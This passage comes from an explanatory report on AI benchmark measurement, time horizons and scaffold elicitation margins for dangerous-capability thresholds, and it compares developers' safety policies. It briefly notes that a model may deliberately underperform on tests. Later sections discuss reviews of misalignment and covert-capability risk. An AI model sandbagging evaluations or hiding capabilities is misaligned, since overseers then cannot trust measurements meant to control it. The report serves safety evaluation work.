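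Chen and colleagues then disguised the tasks. They reworded the bug reports, changed the order of definitions, rewrote the code near the bug, and renamed files and functions. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. When they changed the code itself, they kept a new version only if the tests that used to pass still passed and the bug was still there. The four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change.

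The drop could mean that the disguised tasks were harder, since a human programmer might also struggle if someone renamed everything in Django. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised tasks created after the models' release. Scores on these held up, although the agents needed more steps. This is good evidence that much of the drop on the old tasks came from lost familiarity.

Some of that familiarity is useful. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions on the disguised tasks went into exploring the code, and an agent already familiar with Django's code will save a Django developer time. It won't have the same advantage in a company's private code.

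The experiment shows that familiarity raised these models' scores, but not how much of the gain between generations it explains. To measure that, researchers would have to disguise the tasks for old models too. If disguising the tasks lowered an old model's score by 4 points and a new model's by 12, familiarity would account for 8 points of the gain between them. It would account for none of the gain if both scores fell by the same amount.

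Scores on altered questions can also be hard to interpret. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) slightly changed the conditions of well-known school problems, and leading models of the time lost more than half of their performance. Adding instructions or examples to the prompt didn't fix this. But some models may have treated the changed condition as a typo and answered the original question, and the paper warns against a remedy that would make models too strict about typos. This explanation is less likely for the altered coding tasks described at the start of the report, on which two more recent models lost 13 to 16 points, because the agent can run the code and see what it does.

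### Old tasks as anchors

Replacing a benchmark's tasks protects it from leaks but makes it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's. LiveCodeBench, which takes new problems from programming contests, has grown to 1,055 problems, while older models attempted only 713 or 880. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that ability estimates from different periods of such a benchmark aren't directly comparable unless researchers put them on a common scale.

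The usual way to compare old and new models on the same scale is to keep some old tasks as anchors. Suppose new models do 2 logits better than old ones on the anchors, but 0.5 logits of this come from leaked answers. The estimated gain in ability will be 0.5 logits too high, and the estimated difficulty of every new task will be too high by the same amount, because the models that attempted it seem more able than they are. Anyone who later uses those new tasks as anchors will carry the error into their own estimates.

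Questions in the French IQ tests mostly became harder as the knowledge they required went out of date. Public AI tasks are more likely to become easier, because solutions and discussions of them accumulate online.

Anchors also stop working when models solve nearly all of them. At a score of 50% on 500 equally hard tasks, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is about 0.09 logits, but at 98% it is about 0.32. Mistakes in grading make this worse. If the graders for 2% of the tasks reject correct solutions, a model that solves 97% of the sound tasks scores 95.1%, and one that solves 99.5% scores 97.5%. The real difference of 1.8 logits then looks like 0.7, so progress seems to slow down only because scores are near the test's maximum.

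The best solution is to run old and new models on the same fresh tasks, which makes anchors unnecessary. This only works if someone has kept the old models. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, revised its tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and the earliest ones needed large changes to the scaffold.

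### Chained scales

Researchers can link models that never took the same test, provided that other models took both tests. In this example, only the 2024 model took both:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 model | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2024 model | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| 2026 model | – | 50% | 4 |

If the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the 2024 model's score of 88% implies an ability of 2. Its score of 12% on the new benchmark implies that the new benchmark has a difficulty of 4, so the 2026 model has an ability of 4. But suppose leaks had raised the 2024 model's score on the old benchmark from 73% to 88%. Its ability would then be 1, the new benchmark's difficulty 3 and the 2026 model's ability 3. The leaks would have exaggerated the gain between 2022 and 2026 by a third, even though they didn't affect the scores of either the 2022 or the 2026 model.

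Random errors partly cancel out over a long chain. With four links and an error of 0.3 logits in each, the typical total error is 0.6. If leaks instead raise the estimate by 0.3 at every link, the errors add up to 1.2.

The best-known scale that combines benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes it as based on item response theory, like the Rasch model. Because the ECI doesn't tie ability to any outside quantity, it can combine many kinds of benchmark, but its units are harder to interpret.

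Giving each model a single number also assumes that one ability explains the gains on all the benchmarks. Suppose new models had gained 2 logits in programming and 1 in law. An index that linked the generations through programming tests would show twice as much progress as one that used law tests. The choice of tests matters because progress has been uneven. The ECI was one of four metrics that Epoch AI used to show that progress had accelerated, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and said it would like to include benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

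*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that Anthropic had progressed about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as before. Claims about speed like this one are meaningful only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down. The chain could put every model in the right order without guaranteeing this.

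### Time horizons

METR avoids arbitrary units by measuring difficulty in human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to each agent's results. The formula is

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

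where α depends on the agent's ability and β is how much its log-odds fall when the task becomes twice as long. Suppose α is 3.6, β is 0.6 and time is in minutes. The log-odds are zero when log₂(human time) is 6, so the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. A gain of 0.6 logits would double it to 128.

The formula uses human completion time in place of anchor tasks, which assumes that tasks of a given length are equally hard for old and new models of the same ability. Horizons are easiest to compare if β is also the same for every agent, a condition that resembles equal loadings. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version with one shared β predicted held-out results better than METR's original version on 11 of 12 measures. Any differences in β between models therefore seem too small or too uncertain to be worth estimating separately.

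The straight-line relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take holds less well. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks of these lengths were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

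When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities instead of their horizons, with the abilities rescaled to fit the same chart, the trend was almost identical to METR's original. So METR's trend may show the growth in ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The human times are uncertain too. METR couldn't get valid measurements for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling every task's human time would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

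An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose the horizon seems to have risen from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings, but the "16-hour" tasks really take 8 hours. Then there were only three doublings, and the true doubling time is a third longer. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

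### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR's revision of its task suite in January 2026 showed how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly by correcting their definitions or the times humans take to complete them. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
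|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Estimates for older models tended to fall and those for recent models to rise, though the models' abilities can't have changed. If human time were a perfect measure of task difficulty, the models' horizons would have stayed the same apart from noise. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new estimates mostly stayed within the old margins of error, but those margins allow for a completely new set of tasks, and many of the tasks were the same.

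METR had also moved to a new evaluation platform, and it compared the two with a crossed design, running five models on the old tasks on both platforms. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old platform, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was longer on the new one, at 164 minutes compared with 122. Only three of about 170 tasks showed a significant difference between the platforms, which is fewer than expected by chance. There is therefore little sign of differential item functioning (DIF), though with only five models the test could detect only large shifts. METR concluded that the platform explained only a small share of the changes.

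Models were soon close to the ceiling again. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to show its real limit, and METR had human measurements for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Evaluators can also be left without a common scale for comparing models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and one task, which involved training a small language model quickly. The judgment may well be right, but evaluators can't tell from one task whether a gain is spread evenly.

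In November 2026, METR published results on new and longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially. The new tasks can measure more of what the best models can do, but the time humans take may not predict the difficulty of these tasks as it did for shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again as tasks get longer.

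METR also added work that is hard to grade automatically. In one task that Newsroom America describes, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 produce evaluation designs that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the designs were clearly below it. So models have improved at this kind of work, but from a much lower starting point.

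### Do the gains carry over to real work?

Evidence from inside AI companies looks less impressive. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted.

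Some of this gap may come from how the figures were calculated. Naam converts ECI scores into METR horizons, which assumes the two scales are still related in the same way for the newest models. The 80% threshold also exaggerates differences when human time is a poor guide to difficulty. An agent with a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. If β were 0.3, as it might be for messier work, the 80% horizon would be less than 3 minutes, though the agent would still complete half of the 64-minute tasks.

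The slow growth could have another cause. Employees probably give better models harder tasks, including some that take a person no longer than the old ones did. This would hide some of the progress, whereas leaked tasks would exaggerate it. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks can do most jobs that take an employee 12 hours.

Models' improvement at designing evaluations is some evidence of broader gains, because memorised answers can't explain why models got better at designing something new. But this is only one kind of task, and METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. A large gain on many kinds of new work would be stronger evidence.

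Developers have produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming by using automatic checks to reward models for correct answers during training. The gains can carry over to new problems, so this training differs from preparing for a particular benchmark. But they may carry over less to work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing a research direction or judging an argument. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks therefore doesn't show how fast models are improving at such work.

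## What should a dangerous-capability threshold be measured on?

Some AI developers plan stronger safeguards for when their models reach certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. To test whether a model has reached such a threshold, evaluators have to run it in some scaffold, and the result may depend on which one they use.

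A dangerous-capability threshold should apply to the best agent that anyone builds from a model while it is available, because how much harm the model can do depends on that agent. Nobody can measure that agent's capability before the model is released, so evaluators can only test the scaffolds they have and leave a margin for better ones.

### Three scores for one model

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks. The same model could have three different scores:

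| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| The model in one reference scaffold | 20% |
| The model in the best of five scaffolds that the developer tries | 33% |
| The model in the best of 20 scaffolds that people build after release | 42% |

The gaps between these figures follow from how much scaffolds differed on Terminal-Bench 2.0, as calculated below.

The first score is the most useful for comparing models, but a threshold depends on a model's absolute score, which tends to vary more between scaffolds than its rank does.

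The second score is closer to the real danger, but it depends on how hard the developer tries. A developer that tested only the reference scaffold would report 20% for the same model, making it look safer. Outside evaluators often have little time to test more scaffolds. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release and ran a small number of evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models.

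The third score matters most for harm. If criminals use an agent to break into a hospital's network, the harm to patients is the same even if most of the agent's capability came from the scaffold. This score also depends on who has access to the model and for how long. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, people can keep building scaffolds around them indefinitely.

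Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk. It makes an exception for the threshold on machine learning research, where the company doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than it does. For that threshold, the company may use its own success in speeding up research as evidence, so the second and third scores should be close together.

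A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, in which case even the highest measured score would be too low.

### Why the source of a gain still matters

Evaluators should decide what to do next based partly on how much of a gain came from the model, even if a threshold should apply to the best agent regardless of what made it good.

Suppose a model scored 20% last year and someone now gets 40% from the same weights with a new scaffold. Other old models may have become more dangerous too, so evaluators should retest them all with the new scaffold. If the gain had come from new weights in the old scaffold, evaluators would only need to test the new model.

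The source of a capability gain also determines who can add it after release. Anyone with access to the model can write a scaffold or pay for more tokens. Further training requires either the weights or a service that lets customers train the model, which the developer can refuse to offer. A developer that keeps the weights private and offers no such service therefore needs a margin mainly for scaffolds and larger token budgets, while one that publishes the weights also needs a margin for further training.

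Some gains are more likely to continue than others. Raising a time limit that kept cutting an agent off may improve its score a lot, but only once. An evaluator who attributed that improvement to the model's weights would expect too large a gain from the next model.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for the automation of AI research, includes the source of the gain in its definition. It can be crossed in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI abilities could improve at twice the earlier rate, provided that automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase and that further acceleration seems likely. A speedup from hiring more people or buying more chips wouldn't count. In Anthropic's example, larger computers and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain, so doubling the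 rate of progress would give a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) over the same period.

This definition is hard to apply because staff, computing power and AI tools all tend to grow at once, much as developers often upgrade the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and in July 2026 it revised the definition to settle one difficult case. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress were slowing enough to keep the overall rate constant.

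### What do current policies require?

Anthropic's policy dates from July 2026 and Google DeepMind's from April 2026. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that it was still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

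| | Scaffolds and elicitation | Safety margin | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No set scaffold or amount of effort | No set margin | Every 3–6 months, and for significantly more capable models |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate" scaffolds, computing power and other aids | Alert thresholds that should give early warning | For new versions with a material gain in ability, and more often if progress is fast |
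| OpenAI | The best scaffolds available, on a version of the model that rarely refuses | Treats any single result as a lower bound | For new frontier models and significant changes in how people can use a model |
| EU Code | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches what misusers could do | Required, but with no set size | When a change undermines the case for safety, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

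None of the four sets a number for the margin or names a reference scaffold. Such omissions seem to be common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven companies' policies covered elicitation and nine covered the frequency of testing, while 12 covered accountability.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both aim for something like the third score. Google DeepMind wants to assess the systems that people "will likely" produce with a model, and OpenAI tries to approximate the most that attackers could get out of it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI also separates tests that it can run often from rarer, more rigorous "deep dives". The frequent tests probably won't include much work on scaffolds, so they need a larger margin.

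Until October 2024, Anthropic's testing method included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a 6× buffer below the threshold, measured in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Anthropic then replaced these rules with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of adversaries and an informal estimate of how much further progress would add to a model's abilities. It said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

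The current policy relies more on published risk reports explaining why Anthropic thinks the risks are acceptable. The change went well beyond testing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes a dispute in which Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

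The right margin depends on the task and on who has access, so there is a good case for flexibility in choosing one. But without a number, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's margin has shrunk. If a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, for example, the company may change the threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but a threshold that rises each time a model reaches it wouldn't give much protection.

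The policies also differ in how they handle a new scaffold for an old model. Google DeepMind formally checks for a change in ability once it finishes a further round of training, though it also monitors models after release. Anthropic's extra analyses cover newly released or internally used models that exceed earlier ones. Its regular risk reports cover every publicly available model, but a scaffold that appeared just after one report might not be covered until the next, up to six months later. The EU Code handles this better because it includes access to more tools and more computing power at run time among its examples of changes that can require an updated report. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly required a full reassessment after six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

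### How much can elicitation add?

The best-known early estimates are by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They expressed the benefit of a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. Suppose a new way of prompting raises a model's score from 40% to 50%. If a model trained with five times as much compute would score 50% with the old prompts, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

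Most of the techniques studied had gains of more than 5×, and some had gains of more than 20×. Techniques that required extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. These estimates are old, and they depend on the benchmark, since a search tool may help a lot with factual questions but not with arithmetic. But they suggest that Anthropic's 6× buffer was fairly small, because one good technique discovered after the test could have used up all of it.

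In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had seven models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker with enough money could raise the budget in the same way without any technical skill.

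Newer models made a bigger difference. In one of the simulated attacks, which had 32 steps, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same number. But these gains took 18 months, whereas people can buy more tokens the day a model comes out.

A new scaffold may add little if the old one is already good. In February 2026, METR reported that Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex did not have significantly longer time horizons than the same models in METR's own scaffolds. This is reassuring about METR's scaffolds, but Claude Code and Codex are general programming tools, and a scaffold built for one kind of attack might do better.

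The differences can also be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 63.4% on SWE-bench Verified across nine scaffolds, a range of 1.2 logits. That is almost as wide as the gap in the hacking example.

### Working out a margin

In log-odds, the model's score of 20% is −1.39 and the threshold of 50% is 0, so the gap is 1.39. Whether a better scaffold could close that gap depends on how much scores differ between scaffolds.

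Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench 2.0 imply a variance of about 0.22 for the scaffold and 0.10 for the pairing of model and scaffold. These add up to 0.32, so one model's ability varies across scaffolds with a standard deviation of √0.32, or about 0.57 logits.

If these abilities follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 random scaffolds will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected ability is then

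−1.39 + 1.87 × 0.57 = −0.32

which corresponds to a score of about 42%. The same calculation works for other numbers of scaffolds:

| Scaffolds | Score at the expected ability of the best one | Chance that at least one reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 42% | 14% |
| 100 | 51% | 53% |

There is about a one in seven chance that the best of 20 scaffolds will reach the threshold. With 100 scaffolds, the chance is more than one in two.

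Evaluators can also work backwards from an acceptable risk to the score that should raise an alarm. If they want at most a 5% chance that any of 20 scaffolds reaches the threshold, the model's average must be at least 2.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 logits, below it. That puts the alarm at about 17%, so the model that scored 20% would set it off. For 100 scaffolds, the alarm would have to be at about 13%.

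Testing many scaffolds is better than relying on this calculation alone, but the highest of many scores is partly luck. With 100 tasks, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 0.25 logits. The best measured score among 20 scaffolds would average about 44%, while that scaffold's true score would be closer to 40%. Running the best few scaffolds again on new tasks would remove most of this error.

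### What could make the margin too small or too large?

The estimate of 42% is sensitive to its assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Best of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| The standard deviation is 1.1 logits | 66% |
| New scaffolds are on average 0.5 logits better than old ones | 54% |
| The 20 scaffolds are close copies of five designs | 33% |
| The tasks vary in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 2 logits | 33% |
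| The reference scaffold is already one standard deviation better than average | 29% |

The standard deviation matters most. The 35 crossed runs on SWE-bench Verified imply a figure of roughly 1.1, but so few runs leave it very uncertain. Neither benchmark measures a dangerous ability, and scaffolds might differ more or less on hacking or biology than on ordinary programming.

The calculation also treats future scaffolds as random draws from those on a leaderboard. This probably makes the estimate too low, because developers copy what works and improve it. Attackers may also use much larger token budgets or train the model further, and they may need only one success. If an agent has a 42% chance of completing an attack and can try five times independently without anyone stopping it, its chance of succeeding at least once is 93%.

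Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Part of the variance for the pairing is luck, so the true standard deviation is probably below 0.57 logits. The best scaffold for a model may also be hard to identify. A criminal group without an expensive set of test tasks might choose a popular scaffold and never learn that another works better.

The basic calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, so a gain of 1.06 logits helps equally with all of them. If some tasks are nearly impossible and others very easy, the same gain changes the total score less. Evaluators who have results for each task can avoid this problem by estimating the model's ability directly.

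The 42% figure is therefore best treated as a rough guide to how much margin might be needed. It is good evidence against treating a score of 20% in one ordinary scaffold as comfortably below a 50% threshold, but much weaker evidence that the true limit is below 50%.

### Does measurement invariance matter for risk?

A cyberattack does the same damage whether or not the scaffold changed what a benchmark measures. This gives safety evaluators a reason, though perhaps not a sufficient one, to ignore measurement invariance and just find the highest score.

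OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. No company can test for such harm directly, so evaluators use proxies, such as hacking exercises or biology questions. A proxy score indicates danger only if the relationship between the score and the danger stays the same.

Suppose that a score of 20% on short hacking exercises usually goes with a 3% chance of breaking into a real company's network. One new scaffold adds a search tool that finds published solutions to the exercises. Another adds a long-term memory that helps with attacks lasting several days but not with short exercises. If each adds 1.5 logits to what it affects, the results are:

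| | Score on the exercises | Chance of a real break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold | 20% | 3% |
| With the search tool | 53% | 3% |
| With the long-term memory | 20% | 12% |

If the threshold were 50% on the exercises, the search tool would cause a false alarm. The memory would make the agent about four times as likely to succeed in a real attack without changing its exercise score.

An invariance test could detect the first problem if evaluators included some newly written exercises with no published solutions, because the search tool wouldn't help with those. The test would miss the second problem because the memory has no effect on any of the exercises. To detect it, evaluators would need tasks more like real attacks, such as the UK institute's simulated networks.

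For some threats, researchers can get closer to measuring the danger. Anthropic's weapons threshold concerns how much a model helps people, so researchers can compare how well people with basic training do with and without the model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results" in such trials on biology. But researchers still have to choose a scaffold for the participants to use, and they can't safely have anyone carry out the final steps.

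A survey can be a misleading proxy too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey about model use in arguing that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the results.

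METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then, METR had run its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any key domain. The lack of such reports is useful evidence because it concerns the best result anyone had reached, in any scaffold. But this evidence only becomes available after release. It would also be less convincing for cyberattacks, since criminals have good reasons not to report their successes.

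### When safety depends on what a model can't do

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because safeguards would stop it, or because it wouldn't try. Better scaffolds are the biggest problem for the first argument, because it requires an upper limit on what the model can do with any scaffold, and tests show only what it can do with the scaffolds tried.

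METR's reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) show how much can depend on the choice of what to measure a threshold on. In the section on models that might act against their developers' intentions, Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic says one limitation of the argument is that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

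In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They based that judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

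Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so the reviewers didn't try to elicit better performance from the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

This reassurance may not last long. Suppose that models' time horizons double every four months and each doubling is worth 0.6 logits. If the developer of the model that scored 20% always tests in an average scaffold, its models will take about nine months to close the gap of 1.39 logits. With the best of 20 scaffolds, the gap is only 0.32 logits, and the developer's models would close it in about two months.

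For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had much better access, including to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is supposed to leave time to prepare. How much time depends partly on how quickly people can get more out of existing models.
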